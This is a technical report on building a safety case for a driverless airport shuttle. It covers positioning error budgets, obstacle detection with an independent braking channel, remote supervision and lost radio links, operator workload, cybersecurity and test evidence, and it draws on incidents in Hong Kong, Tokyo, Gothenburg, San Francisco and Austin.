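Suppose satellite and lidar positioning each produce an undetected error above 0.30 m once in 10,000 hours. If 1% of these errors have a common cause, both are wrong together about once in a million hours, which is a hundred times the target rate. One remedy is a camera that measures the distance to the painted lane edge without using the map or satellites. The camera would need continuous markings. Many aprons lack these, but an airport can paint them.

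### Losing position at 20 km/h

If the shuttle loses both satellite and lidar positioning on a straight stretch and drifts sideways by 1% of the distance it travels, it uses up the 0.30 m allowance after 30 m. At 20 km/h, that takes 5.4 seconds.

This assumes that the position was perfect when the outage began. If the protection level was already 0.20 m, only 0.10 m remains, enough for 10 m of travel or 1.8 seconds. The shuttle also has to stop within the available distance. A gentle stop takes about 13 m, so even with a perfect starting position the shuttle must start braking within 17 m, or about three seconds. With a starting protection level of 0.20 m, a gentle stop is too long, and the shuttle must start a firmer 9 m stop almost at once.

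The aircraft crossing is harder because the shuttle must not stop on it. The shuttle travels 46 m to clear the crossing, and the drift reaches 0.46 m over that distance. In a 3.5 m lane, that exceeds the alert limit even if the shuttle enters with no error. If the airport widens the lane to 4.5 m at the crossing, the limit rises to 0.80 m, and the shuttle can safely enter with a protection level of up to 0.34 m.

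A wrong position can be more dangerous than a missing one, because the shuttle steers to correct an error that doesn't exist. If a bad satellite position moves the estimate 1 m to the left, the shuttle steers right. At a sideways speed of 0.5 m/s, it uses up the 0.30 m margin in 0.6 seconds. Limiting such corrections to 0.1 m/s would give the monitoring software three seconds to detect the problem.

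### Two experiments from 2026

*Incremental-Smoothing-Based ARAIM Protection Levels* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of protection levels on two drives in Hong Kong. The tests combined a satellite receiver with an inertial sensor and compared the results with a more precise reference system. They did not use centimetre-level corrections, so the errors are much larger than a shuttle could tolerate.

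| Result | 22 km of fairly open road | 4.5 km among tall buildings |
|---|---|---|
| Positions with a valid protection level | 1,310 | 1,241 |
| Largest horizontal error among them | 11.7 m | 56.5 m |
| Average horizontal protection level | 12.9 m | 26.0 m |
| Horizontal errors above the protection level | 0 | 0 |
| Share of time usable with a 15 m alert limit | 87.7% | 20.8% |
| Independent horizontal samples | About 24 | About 44 |

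Hu and colleagues found no missed alarms in 2,551 positions, but consecutive errors were so similar that the positions amount to only about 68 independent samples. When n independent samples contain no failures, the true failure rate could be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. For the open road, this upper limit is 12%. Hu and colleagues accept that their data fall far short of validating their target of 1 in 10 million.

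On the open road, 79.2% of horizontal errors were larger than three times the standard deviation the system estimated, compared with 0.27% for a Gaussian distribution. The position estimates were off by an average of 7.2 m in the north–south direction, probably because of slowly changing errors such as atmospheric delay. The protection levels included allowances for such offsets and for satellite faults. The error exceeded a simpler bound without these allowances once, by 2 cm, which is within the uncertainty of the reference system.

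The team then added artificial errors to the satellite measurements. The software rejected sudden errors of 60 m on one satellite and 80 m on two. When the error on one satellite grew by 2 m every second, it never triggered the test for that satellite, although the protection level still covered the resulting position error. When the team gave several GPS satellites different errors, the first alarm came after six seconds. The protection level also covered the position error during that delay, but the shuttle would have travelled 33 m before the alarm.

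In the undisturbed run, the system lost its protection level once in 22 minutes, for one second. Inertial sensing could cover a gap that short, so the shuttle would not need to stop.

Lidar errors are usually smaller, but their uncertainty estimates can be even less reliable. *Safety-Critical LiDAR-Inertial Odometry With On-Manifold Deterministic Protection Level* (Zhu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) tested several systems that track a robot's movement without a prior map. It used each system's uncertainty estimate to draw a region that should contain the true position 99.73% of the time.

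On data from a wheeled robot, the error bounds from FAST-LIO2, a common positioning system, contained the true position about 0.05% of the time. Those from another system, PALoc, contained it between 13% and 74% of the time, depending on the assumed sensor noise. A third method reached 85%, but its average position error was about 5 m. Developers had mostly focused on making such systems accurate, and less on whether their error bounds were right.

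Zhu's team proposed a method that assumes every sensor error stays within a fixed bound and calculates the region containing all positions consistent with those bounds. The region contained the true position in every test, but in indoor tests it averaged 1.8 m across, three times the 0.60 m that a limit of 0.30 m on each side allows. When the team switched off the check for weak directions, the share of true positions inside the region fell from 100% to zero in a long corridor. A shuttle driving beside a long fence could have the same problem.

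A shuttle would probably rely on corrected satellite positions combined with lidar matched to a prior map, and neither experiment used that combination. A supplier who claims a 0.30 m limit with an integrity risk of 1 in 100 million therefore needs much stronger evidence than either experiment provides. Reid and colleagues point out that gathering that evidence through test driving alone could take decades.

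Deliberately causing each failure on the route would give more useful evidence. Engineers could block the satellite signals, send false corrections, move mapped objects and park aircraft beside the lane, while a survey-grade system records the true position. They should report the results for each stretch of road, because an average over the whole route could hide large position errors at one corner.

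### What the standards ask for

ISO 26262, ISO 21448 and UL 4600 set no limit on position error, so the supplier has to justify its own limit in the safety case. If reflected satellite signals cause a position error while the receiver is working correctly, the error falls under ISO 21448.

Singapore's aviation regulator, CAAS, asks for "accurate and effective geo-location capabilities" and an automatic check that the navigation equipment works. It also expects daily checks of the navigation system, recalibration of the sensors' positions and angles, and a contingency plan for navigation errors. It sets no numerical limit on position error. In live trials, a vehicle passes only if it doesn't deviate from its designated route, but CAAS's circular doesn't define how far off the route counts as a deviation. The airport and the supplier should agree on that distance before the trial.

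One of the circular's driving rules does imply a limit on error. A vehicle waiting at a stop line should have its front no more than 1.5 m short of the line. If the shuttle aims to stop 0.75 m short, its combined error from positioning, mapping and braking can be up to 0.75 m in either direction.

The automatic equipment check can also give false reassurance, since a fault-free receiver can still report a wrong position. The airport could also test the position itself by starting the shuttle each morning from a marked bay with surveyed coordinates, and keeping it out of service if its estimate was more than 0.10 m out. This would detect a shifted antenna or a wrong correction setting, but not a signal reflection at a terminal 1 km away.

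## Showing that the vehicle detects obstacles and gives way

A shuttle that measures its position to within 0.30 m can still run over a worker kneeling in its lane. The shuttle has to detect the worker (perception) and then decide whether to stop, slow down or give way. Perception and decisions can fail separately, so the safety case needs a claim about each. It also needs a claim about what happens when the shuttle meets another vehicle that makes its own decisions.

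### What a detection claim has to contain

A claim like "detects obstacles at up to 100 m" is too vague to test. A testable claim for the illustrative shuttle might be that it detects a crouching worker in its lane at least 15 m ahead, in rain of up to 20 mm/h, by day or under the floodlights, and misses the worker in no more than one of a stated number of such encounters.

The 15 m allows for a gentle stop, which takes about 13 m. With crossing traffic, the layout of the site can matter more than the sensor. Suppose the corner of a building at a junction is 4 m from the centre line of each road. If the shuttle and a tractor each approach at 20 km/h on a collision course, the building hides them from each other until they are both 8 m from the point where their paths cross. The shuttle can still make a hard stop, which takes 6 m, but not a gentle one. To stop gently, it would have to approach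 at about 13 km/h.

On routes planned for driverless cargo tractors at Tokyo's Narita and Haneda airports, Japan's Civil Aviation Bureau (2023) found that the tractors could not detect other vehicles around blind corners or past a sharp bend where lanes merged. They also could not detect jet blast at one aircraft stand. The bureau sorted the remedies into new operating rules, shared infrastructure and better vehicle technology. For a blind corner, a sensor on a post may be cheaper and more reliable than a better sensor on every vehicle.

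The miss rate should be measured per encounter, although developers often score detectors per image. A camera that takes ten images a second gives the detector many chances to find the same worker. If the detector missed the worker in 10% of images at random, it would miss five in a row once in 100,000 times. But the misses are not random, because a detector that misses a worker in a dark, wet jacket in one image will probably miss them in the next.

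Even a low rate of missed detections can be too high for a large fleet. Suppose each of 200 shuttles meets one person a day who is in its path and does not move away. The fleet would have 73,000 such encounters a year, and a system that detects 99.9% of these people would hit 73 of them.

The claim must also cover what the shuttle does when it cannot identify an object or when its view is blocked. It should treat any unidentified solid object as something it must not hit. It should also treat any hidden area as one that may contain a person, and drive slowly enough to stop within the distance visible to its sensors.

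### Crouching workers, cables and wings

Developers who train and test mainly on public roads collect few examples of the objects that matter on an apron.

| Object | Why the shuttle might miss it | What the supplier or airport can do |
|---|---|---|
| Crouching worker | Half the height of a standing person and a different shape | Test with dummies in several postures, including beside wheels |
| Cable or hose | Only a few centimetres high | Keep cables and hoses off the route, or run them under a ramp |
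| Tow bar | The gap between a tractor and its load looks like free space | Treat the tractor, bar and load as one object |
| Overhanging equipment | A scanner at shin height sees only the open space beneath it | Check the full height and width of the shuttle's path |
| Aircraft wing | Nothing touches the ground below it | Check the full height, and map the space each aircraft type occupies |

Suppose a low-mounted lidar has beams 0.5 degrees apart. At 15 m the beams are 13 cm apart, so about 13 of them hit a standing worker and six hit a crouching one. A hose 5 cm thick can lie between two beams until the shuttle is less than 6 m away, when even hard braking may not stop it in time. A site rule for hoses is therefore safer than claiming that the shuttle will detect them.

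Large protruding objects are easier to detect. According to Mok, the Hong Kong bus that hit a tow tractor in August 2025 had first detected the tractor's rear sticking out into its lane.

### A second, simpler channel

Most automated driving systems rely on learned models, which developers train on labelled examples instead of programming with explicit rules. A learned model can recognise a worker half hidden behind a dolly and predict where the worker will walk. It can also miss an object unlike anything in its training data, and nobody can list all such objects in advance.

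A second channel can be much cruder. It has its own lidar or radar, its own computer and its own connection to the brakes. Many times a second, it reads the shuttle's speed and wheel angle, calculates the space the shuttle will sweep through before it can stop, and brakes if anything solid is there, without needing to identify the object.

A crash in Tokyo shows what can happen without one. On 29 August 2025 an automated bus was driving through Hachioji, in the west of the city, at about 20 km/h, with a driver on board to supervise. It suddenly turned left and hit a tree at about 10 km/h, and three of the 15 people on board suffered minor injuries. The model had previously received level 4 approval elsewhere. The Tokyo Metropolitan Government (2025) gave three technical causes in *八王子市（高尾地区）における自動運転バスの衝突事故*:

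1. The control software read a target position that was 22 seconds old and steered back towards it. This design error had been there since development.
2. A limit on sharp steering, meant to prevent skids and rollovers, did not work at such a low speed. The software could therefore command the wheels to turn about 25 degrees left.
3. The collision-avoidance function did not activate, because the software registered no tree ahead. It had apparently checked the path it had planned, and not the one on which the turned wheels were taking the bus.

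The bus had cameras and other sensors but no independent collision-avoidance function. In December the Tokyo government called for one that brakes regardless of the driving state. It also called for timestamps on position data and a limit on sudden steering at low speed.

The second channel must use the measured wheel angle. With its wheels turned 25 degrees, a shuttle with a 3 m wheelbase turns in a circle with a radius of about 6.4 m, so a channel that checked only straight ahead would also have missed the tree.

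| Situation | Learned system alone | With the second channel |
|---|---|---|
| Worker in an unusual posture | May not recognise a person | Brakes for a solid object |
| Shuttle leaves its planned path | May check the wrong path | Brakes if it uses the measured wheel angle |
| Hose on the ground | May miss it | Probably misses it too, since it must ignore small bumps |
| Worker about to step out | May predict this and slow down | No help until the worker is in the shuttle's path |
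| Vehicle with right of way about to pull out | May predict this and wait | No help until the vehicle is in the shuttle's path |
| Dense spray | May recognise it as spray | May brake for nothing |

If the second channel caught 95% of the people the learned system missed, the 73 collisions a year would fall to fewer than four. The supplier has to measure that rate on the cases the learned system missed, because ordinary pedestrian tests would include few of the cases that are hard for both channels, such as people in dark, wet clothing.

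### What false alarms cost

A tram hit an automated bus from behind in Gothenburg, Sweden, about an hour after the bus entered passenger service. The Machine Record's *A tram ran into the back of Vy's autonomous bus in Gothenburg* draws on the operator's internal investigation, which the Swedish transport agency released in November 2026. On 25 May an oncoming tour bus passed close to the centre line, and the automated bus braked from 27 km/h to a stop in 2.84 seconds. The tram, which was about 12 m behind, hit it at about 22 km/h. Nobody was seriously hurt. The operator concluded that the tram had probably followed too closely, but that the hard braking may have disrupted traffic.

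The bus's average deceleration was about 2.6 m/s², though the peak was presumably higher. In a hard stop, the shuttle decelerates at 5 m/s², almost twice the bus's average. A baggage tractor following the shuttle on a wet road with heavy, unbraked dollies has to be about 12 m behind to avoid a collision if its driver takes a second to react.

False alarms can also tempt engineers to make the second channel less sensitive, especially if it brakes for every patch of spray, as several of AWARD's vehicles did in heavy rain. A better remedy is to brake in two stages. On weak evidence of an obstacle at 15 m, the shuttle brakes gently for half a second while its sensors gather more data. It loses less than 3 km/h if the object turns out to be spray, and still has room for a hard stop if it is a person. Two-stage braking doesn't help when somebody steps out 6 m ahead, so the supplier should report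 missed detections and false alarms together, at the same sensitivity setting.

### What the standards require of learned components

ISO 21448 lists three ways a vehicle can be dangerous when no part has failed: the system perceives its surroundings wrongly, it handles variations in sensor data badly, or its decision-making algorithm does something people don't expect. The standard describes all three as particularly relevant to machine learning.

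Developers must set an acceptance criterion for the remaining risk and a validation target, which is the result that would show they have met the criterion. For the shuttle, the criterion might be at most one collision with an undetected person in ten years across the fleet, and the target might be a certain number of test encounters without a missed detection. The standard has separate clauses on verifying sensing, planning and actuation, followed by one on the integrated system.

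ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), deals with the learned model itself. It describes properties of AI systems that can support a safety argument. It covers machine learning in general, without detailing particular methods such as deep neural networks. ISO already lists it as due for revision. Like ISO 21448, it formally covers only series-production road vehicles.

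Much of this work concerns data. ISO's August 2024 draft covers a dataset from safety analysis and requirements through verification to maintenance. For the shuttle, a supplier would have to show that the data include crouching workers at night and in rain, and that the test images come from different days and places than the training images. The draft also covers inputs unlike the training data and gradual changes in the surroundings. For example, if a new ground-handling company dresses its staff in purple vests, the old test results may no longer apply. Retraining the model on purple vests could make it worse at detecting orange ones, so the draft pairs retraining with renewed validation and approval.

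ISO/PAS 8800 only partly covers a sensor on a post at a blind corner. It covers how object detection by outside equipment affects the vehicle, but not how that equipment's developers build it, so the airport would need a separate safety argument for the sensor. Neither document sets a maximum miss rate, a detection range or a false-alarm rate, or requires a second channel.

### Two buses at a T-junction

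At about 4.20 pm on 22 June 2025, two empty driverless staff buses collided at a T-junction in the restricted area of Hong Kong's airport. They had arrived at the same time, one on the main road and one on the side road. The bus on the main road paused for more than three seconds. The software on the other bus classified it as stationary, and that other bus moved off. TVB News reported that one bus hit the other's right side.

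The buses touched at 2.2 km/h, according to The Standard, and the damage was superficial. Steven Yiu of the airport authority said that the safety systems had worked and that the buses had come almost to a stop 0.3 seconds apart. At 2.2 km/h, a bus covers about 18 cm in that time.

The authority suspended all its driverless buses and asked the technology supplier for a report. Chiu (2025), in *CE*, reports that the government ordered an in-depth investigation. In RTHK's *Autonomous bus runs partially resume after collision* (2025), the engineer Tsang Kim-fung suggested three possible causes: a sensor fault or misreading, a software error about right of way, or a communications failure. Yiu's account best fits the software error. The authority appears not to have published a full investigation report, so the public explanation relies on what the bus operator announced within days. That announcement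 does not explain why the bus on the main road paused.

That afternoon, it could have been true that each bus detected the other, that each braked, and that the braking kept the impact slow. A claim that two buses never enter the same junction together would have been false, and no test of a single bus could have established it. Suppose one bus follows the rule "pause, then continue when the way is clear" and the other follows "if a vehicle stays still for three seconds, go round it". Each rule is reasonable by itself, but at a junction both buses can set off at once. Human drivers usually settle who goes first with a glance or a wave.

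Hong Kong's rule that other traffic must give way to driverless vehicles doesn't determine which bus should have given way either, since both were driverless. The airport's driverless vehicles had covered about 2.3 million km by then, but that is limited evidence of how safely they handle meeting one another, because the early fleet was small and its vehicles seldom met. According to The Standard, a lawmaker noted that the route was new and that testing on it had begun only about six months earlier. If the roads stay the same, the number of meetings between driverless vehicles grows roughly with the square of the fleet's size, so going from the 61 vehicles of June 2025 to the planned 200 would produce about 11 times as many.

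The authority announced three corrections: lower approach speeds at junctions, more time for braking, and better communication between vehicles. It expected to finish them within one to two weeks. One bus route had already reopened, and the other two were to follow over two to four weeks, after tests.

Lower speeds and earlier braking reduce the harm a misunderstanding can cause. Communication can prevent a misunderstanding, but only between vehicles equipped for it. As reported, none of the corrections directly changes the assumption that a paused vehicle will stay where it is. A human-driven tractor can also pause for three seconds and then pull out. METRO Magazine's *Google autonomous car strikes Calif. city bus* (2016) reports that in February 2016 a self-driving Google car moving at less than 2 mph hit a city bus in California because the car's software and its test driver expected the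 bus to let it in.

The illustrative shuttle needs a stricter rule. To clear a 3.5 m lane from a standstill, it must travel 9.5 m, including its own 6 m length. At 1 m/s² this takes about 4.4 seconds. A paused bus 3 m from the junction could reach it in about 2.4 seconds at the same acceleration. The shuttle should therefore wait, however long the bus has been still, unless the bus has confirmed that it will hold its position.

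This rule could leave two shuttles waiting for each other indefinitely. They need a tie-break, such as a permit for the junction that only one vehicle can hold at a time and that expires if unused. If the radio link fails, both should stop at their lines and call the control centre.

Engineers can check the rule in simulation by varying the length of the pause from 0 to 10 seconds and the gap between arrivals from −3 to 3 seconds, both in half-second steps, with the link working and with it failed. That makes 546 cases. They should then repeat the worst cases with two real shuttles, and again with a tractor driver told to hesitate.

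## Supervising the vehicle remotely and surviving lost communications

The illustrative shuttle has no driver to resolve a deadlock at a junction or help a passenger who faints, so people in a control centre have to do both over a radio link. They can make mistakes, be busy with another vehicle or lose contact with the shuttle. The safety case has to show that the shuttle stays safe in all these situations.

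### Monitoring, advice and remote driving

Suppliers use "remote operation" for three different jobs.

| Job | What it adds | What the safety case must then show |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Someone can notice smoke, illness or a shuttle off its route | Alarms reach a person who is free to act |
| Advice | Someone can settle a doubt, such as whether a parked tractor is about to move | The vehicle rejects unsafe advice |
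| Remote driving | Someone can move a stuck vehicle | The delay, picture, speed limit and operator's skill are good enough |

Seven American developers described their remote staff in letters to US Senator Edward Markey. Aurora (2026) wrote that its staff can only advise its driverless trucks, which follow a suggestion only if they can do so safely. Waymo's agents respond to requests for information from its cars, on average within seconds, but do not watch particular cars. Tesla's staff can drive a car remotely as a last resort, but they can take over only at 2 mph or less and cannot exceed 10 mph.

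The illustrative shuttle needs only remote monitoring and advice. Airport staff can quickly reach any point on its 2 km route and move the shuttle with a plug-in hand controller, so remote driving would add a dangerous function for little benefit.

Singapore's guidance is less clear about where advising the vehicle ends and controlling it begins. CAAS says the remote operator issues commands such as "proceed" or "stop", which the vehicle should carry out only if it assesses them as safe. But the same circular expects contingency plans to include ways to take over remotely and override the autonomous function. If the override also switches off the vehicle's safety check, the vehicle will no longer reject unsafe commands when people are under most pressure. The airport and the supplier should agree in writing which checks stay on during an override.

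### Too slow for a rescue

It takes time to send pictures to the control centre and commands back to the vehicle. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey on the companies' answers, gives average one-way delays ranging from about 100 to at least 300 milliseconds. At Motional, a robotaxi developer, information takes 300 milliseconds to reach the operator and 80 milliseconds to travel back to the vehicle.

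Suppose a worker steps out 8 m ahead of the shuttle, and an operator with Motional's delays happens to be watching. The picture takes 0.3 seconds to arrive, the operator takes a second to react, and the command takes another 0.08 seconds to reach the shuttle. By then the shuttle has travelled 7.7 m, so its brakes come on about 30 cm from the worker. The earlier steering fault leaves 0.4 seconds to respond, and the two transmissions take up 0.38 of those.

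A level 4 safety case therefore can't assume that remote staff will intervene in time. It can rely on them for slower work, such as sending medics or a recovery truck, provided that a lost message leads to the safe outcome. The clearance rule for the aircraft crossing already meets this condition, because if the link fails, the shuttle's "clear" report never arrives and the aircraft waits.

The senator's office argues that cars designed to pull over when they lose contact depend on their remote staff more than the companies admit. This is true of the service, which stops without those staff, but it is true of safety only if the vehicle needs help to stop safely or endangers someone else once stopped.

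### When the link fails

A vehicle that stops at every brief dropout would rarely finish a trip. If each of 200 shuttles lost contact for two seconds once an hour, a one-second limit would cause 2,400 needless stops in a 12-hour day. The shuttle can afford to wait longer because its driving does not depend on the link. It exchanges test messages with the control centre every half second and responds to silence in stages:

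| Time without a reply | What the shuttle does | Distance at 20 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | Stops accepting commands to move | 6 m |
| 5 seconds | Treats the link as lost, tells passengers and heads for the next permitted stopping place | 28 m |
| At most 65 seconds | Has parked | 361 m |
| 10 minutes | Still parked; airport staff arrive in person | – |

Stopping each shuttle as soon as it loses contact would be simpler, but a network failure across the whole airport could then leave shuttles on crossings and fire routes. Slowing down would only prolong the time without supervision. If a shuttle loses contact before the aircraft crossing, it waits at the line, because the controller can no longer withdraw its clearance. If it is already on the crossing, it keeps going until it is clear.

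A slow link can be more dangerous than a dead one. An operator may see an empty lane and send "proceed", but a tractor may have pulled in by the time the command arrives 20 seconds later. Every command should therefore carry the time of the picture the operator based it on, and expire two seconds after that time. A frozen picture of an empty road looks like a live one, so the operator's screen also needs a running clock.

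When the link returns, the shuttle should discard old commands and stay parked until an operator logs in again, checks the cabin and the road, and releases it. May Mobility, another of the seven developers, already blocks expired and unauthorised commands.

A second radio network helps only if it doesn't fail at the same time as the first. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that a power cut in San Francisco knocked out mobile networks as well as traffic lights. An airport that uses a private network with a public one as back-up should check how long each would keep working without mains power.

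CAAS asks for a "low latency" network and a safe stop when the network malfunctions, but gives no maximum delay. The draft UN regulation refers to remote functions 19 times but defines only remote termination, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Remote Support for Automated Driving Systems*.

### The bus that stopped correctly

At about 3 pm on 19 August 2025, an empty driverless bus on the apron at Hong Kong's airport detected an aircraft tow tractor ahead. The tractor was at a designated parking stand, but its rear stuck out into the driving lane. The bus would have had to cross into the opposite lane to pass it. The bus stopped and, following protocol, alerted the Integrated Airport Centre, where someone had to intervene.

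A duty officer mistakenly told the bus to resume, and it hit the rear of the stationary tractor. The collision was minor and nobody was hurt, but it was the second involving the airport's driverless buses in two months.

Mok's account gives the authority's preliminary findings but does not explain why the bus carried out the command. The command may have made the software disregard the obstacle, or the bus may have checked its path again and misjudged the tractor's overhang. Retraining the officer would not fix either fault, because the first would need a change to the command system and the second a change to perception.

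CAAS had published its rule on unsafe commands less than three weeks earlier. A bus that complied with it should have stayed where it was, since its sensors had already detected the tractor. Singapore also tests this by having staff send the vehicle unsafe commands, "if relevant", in the phase that checks the control centre. The test is always relevant, because anyone who can send "proceed" can send it at the wrong moment. The vehicle has to meet each requirement at least three times, but a vehicle that obeyed one unsafe command in five would still pass three times in a row about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51). The supplier should therefore repeat the test many times with different obstacles, including overhanging ones.

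A similar error in Texas shows the limits of the rule. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), which gives the US accident investigator's preliminary findings, reports that an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus loading children on 12 January 2026. The car asked remote assistance whether this was a school bus with active signals. An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. There was no crash. Five human drivers also passed the bus.

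In Hong Kong, the bus could have checked the command against a solid object in its path, but the car in Austin had requested guidance because its own assessment was uncertain, so it had little basis for rejecting the answer. The senator's office cites the case as a reason to doubt the companies' assurances that their vehicles ignore dangerous advice.

On the shuttle, an operator should be able to add a hazard but not delete one. The independent obstacle channel should stay on regardless of the operator's commands. If it keeps braking for a plastic bag, someone has to go out and remove the bag. When a question can't be settled by any sensor, such as whether a marshal's signal means "go", a second person should confirm any answer that lets the shuttle move.

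### How many vehicles one person can supervise

Waymo told the senator that it had about 70 agents on duty at any time for more than 3,000 vehicles, or roughly one for every 43. Fusion Processing's British plan was for one operator for every four vehicles, but those operators had a different job because they could also drive.

Singapore sets no fixed limit on the number of vehicles an operator may supervise if the vehicles have already run safely elsewhere. The operator must first demonstrate consistently safe and effective management of all the vehicles on trial. This is sensible, since better vehicles need less help. But a trial on ordinary days provides little evidence of how well the operator would manage when many vehicles need help at once.

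Suppose 200 shuttles each request help once every two hours, and each request takes two minutes to handle. That makes 100 requests an hour, enough to keep 3.3 operators busy. With five operators and requests arriving at random, queueing theory gives an average wait of about 24 seconds.

Now suppose a radio fault stops 60 shuttles at once, and each needs a two-minute check before it restarts. The five operators can handle 2.5 requests a minute, but the other 140 shuttles still send about 1.2. That leaves 1.3 a minute for the backlog, so clearing it takes

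60 / 1.33 ≈ 45 minutes

The airport would need 15 operators, three times its normal staff, to clear the requests in ten minutes. Reducing the number of requests would be cheaper. A supervisor could confirm once that the radio fault is over, and shuttles parked in permitted places with nobody on board could then restart in groups after running self-checks. Operators should begin with any shuttle that is on an aircraft crossing or fire route, or that has a sick passenger on board. The order of release also matters because stalled robotaxis can block one another, according to Stanford CIS.

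Even without a surge, five operators would together give 1,200 answers in a 12-hour day. If they got one in 1,000 wrong, they would average more than one wrong answer a day. Most stops will turn out to be harmless, so operators can easily get into the habit of answering "proceed". To measure this, the airport could occasionally show them a recording of a real obstruction without warning, and count how often they answer "proceed".

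*Risk Assessment for Remote Operation of Level 4 Automated Driving Systems* (Ma, Correa Jullian and colleagues, 2024) identifies 20 hazard scenarios for a remotely supervised fleet and makes the fleet operator responsible for training and suitable working conditions. CAAS requires training on lost and delayed links, refresher courses and a practical test, which staff must retake after a long break from the job. It also expects alertness checks or planned rest but sets no maximum shift length. Practice varies widely. Aurora's staff work 12-hour shifts, while May Mobility's work less than eight hours and take a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked.

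### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

A substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and darkened many traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote agent to confirm that they may go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and that a spike in confirmation requests created a backlog. The company had introduced these checks early in its deployment, and they had worked in smaller power cuts.

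Waymo (2026) reported to California's utilities regulator that the first signals failed at about noon, but requests did not greatly exceed normal levels until about 5 pm. The company suspended service at 5:55 pm. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Not all of these stops were at dark signals, and more than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself. SFCTA, the county transport authority, counted at least 63 cars that people had to retrieve.

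The stops affected people who had never booked a ride. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes an ambulance that arrived 40 minutes late after a disabled Waymo car blocked its way. Emergency dispatchers called the company's hotline 31 times, and one call lasted 53 minutes, mostly on hold. Most of the reports the city received came between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended service. The backlog in the shuttle example would also persist after a suspension, because cancelling new trips doesn't release vehicles that have already stopped.

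Philip Koopman, a vehicle-safety expert, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. That seems right, although the software created the demand for confirmations. Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in such requests and a way to mark a blacked-out area, so that its cars send fewer of them. An airport should also give its fire crews and apron controllers a separate phone line, staffed by people who do not answer the vehicles' requests.

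### Forged commands and software updates

An attacker who can imitate the control centre can do whatever a remote operator can. The usual defence is mutual authentication, where the vehicle and the centre use cryptographic keys to prove their identities to each other. The centre must also verify its own staff, since an attacker with a stolen password could send false commands that look genuine. Waymo and Tesla both require a physical security device at login.

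Limiting what commands can do protects against both attackers and tired officers. If the shuttle has no remote-driving function, nobody can use one to steer it into a worker. If it rejects unsafe commands, a forged "proceed" does no more harm than a mistaken one. But the shuttle has to obey "stop", so an attacker could halt the whole fleet and create the backlog described above. CAAS expects vehicles to stop when they detect a cyberattack, which could have the same effect. The shuttle should therefore respond to a suspicious stop command by driving to a permitted stopping place, relying on its own sensors to detect anything urgent.

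Software updates are a more serious route for an attack because they can remove the safety checks. The shuttle should accept only software that carries the supplier's digital signature, and install it only while parked and empty. A signature proves who issued the software but not that it works, as Volvo's faulty brake update showed, so the airport should try each update on one vehicle before the rest receive it. The independent obstacle channel should have its own update process and keys.

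CAAS tells airports to meet ISO/SAE 21434, the standard for cybersecurity engineering in road vehicles. It requires developers to identify threats, rate their risks and manage them from design to decommissioning, but does not prescribe particular technical defences. Tesla says its security framework is certified to this standard. The certification is evidence of a sound process, but it does not prove that nobody can break into a given car. The standard does not cover systems outside the vehicle, such as the control centre's computers. CAAS partly fills this gap by adding ISO 27001, which covers an organisation's information security.

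UN Regulation 155 makes cybersecurity a condition of type approval in countries that apply it. The manufacturer needs a certificate, valid for at most three years, for its cybersecurity management system, and must report on its monitoring at least once a year. The regulation's list of threats includes forged messages and compromised updates. The companion Regulation 156 covers software updates and requires the vehicle to return to its previous software or a safe state if an update fails. For a shuttle on a closed apron, the airport has to put these duties in its contract. They should last as long as the shuttle is in service, because attackers will keep finding weaknesses after the warranty ends.

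## Testing, and judging how much evidence is enough

Every claim about the shuttle, from its steering fail-over to its refusal of unsafe commands, needs supporting test results. Engineers can collect some of those results in an afternoon, but a small fleet would need decades to produce others.

### What each kind of test can show

| Method | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
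| Simulation | How the driving software reacts to thousands of variations, including dangerous ones | Anything missing from the simulator |
| Closed-track tests | How the real brakes, tyres and sensors perform in chosen situations | How often those situations arise, and situations nobody chose |
| Fault injection | Whether the back-up takes over in time after a given fault | How often the fault occurs |
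| Supervised live running | How the vehicle copes with real traffic, weather and routine | Rare events, and driving with no supervisor on board |

AWARD's tests of an airport baggage tractor show how the first two methods complement each other. On the track, the team ran each scenario about 20 times against criteria written beforehand, such as stopping 2 m (± 1 m) from a static object. Twenty passes in a row would not rule out a high failure rate, because a vehicle that fails 14% of its runs would still pass 20 in a row about 5% of the time (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05).

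In the track tests, the tractor also braked less hard than its maximum setting of 3.5 m/s². When a pedestrian dummy appeared from behind a parked car, the tractor took two seconds to stop. Kivikangas and colleagues calculate from this that it slowed at an average of roughly 2.5 m/s² after its reaction time. From 15 km/h, the difference adds about a metre to the stopping distance. A simulator that assumed 3.5 m/s² would have reported some collisions as near misses.

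AWARD used simulation for cases that were too dangerous or awkward to stage, such as a person running out at 10 km/h in front of a tractor towing 6 tonnes. If the tractor was 10 m away when the person started to run, it stopped in time without the trailer but hit them with it. On a right turn, the loaded tractor hit a pedestrian in dry weather and in rain of 20 mm/h, but not in rain of 100 mm/h, because the heavier rain had disturbed its sensors and it was already driving very slowly. A pass in bad weather therefore needs checking, since the vehicle may have been barely moving.

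In AWARD's tests in real heavy rain, the false emergency stops came partly from water that collected on the sensor rack faster than it drained. The simulator did not reproduce this problem because it had no model of the sensor housing.

A simulator's credibility has to be established for each use. The simulator should run the same driving software as the vehicle, as AWARD's did, and engineers should repeat some track tests in it with identical settings. They should compare distances and times as well as passes and failures, using tolerances agreed in advance. The comparison should include some track runs that were not used to tune the model. Suppose the shuttle stops in 6.4 m on the track but in 5.9 m in the simulator. Until the difference is explained, any simulated stop that ends less than half a metre from a person should count as a collision. EU Regulation 2022/1426 also requires manufacturers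 to show that their simulation tools are credible.

Live driving can't replace fault injection. Singapore's longer test programme includes about 2,000 hours of live driving. If each of the shuttle's two steering channels fails once in 100,000 hours, as assumed earlier, the chance that either will fail in that time is about 4%.

### Singapore's two frameworks

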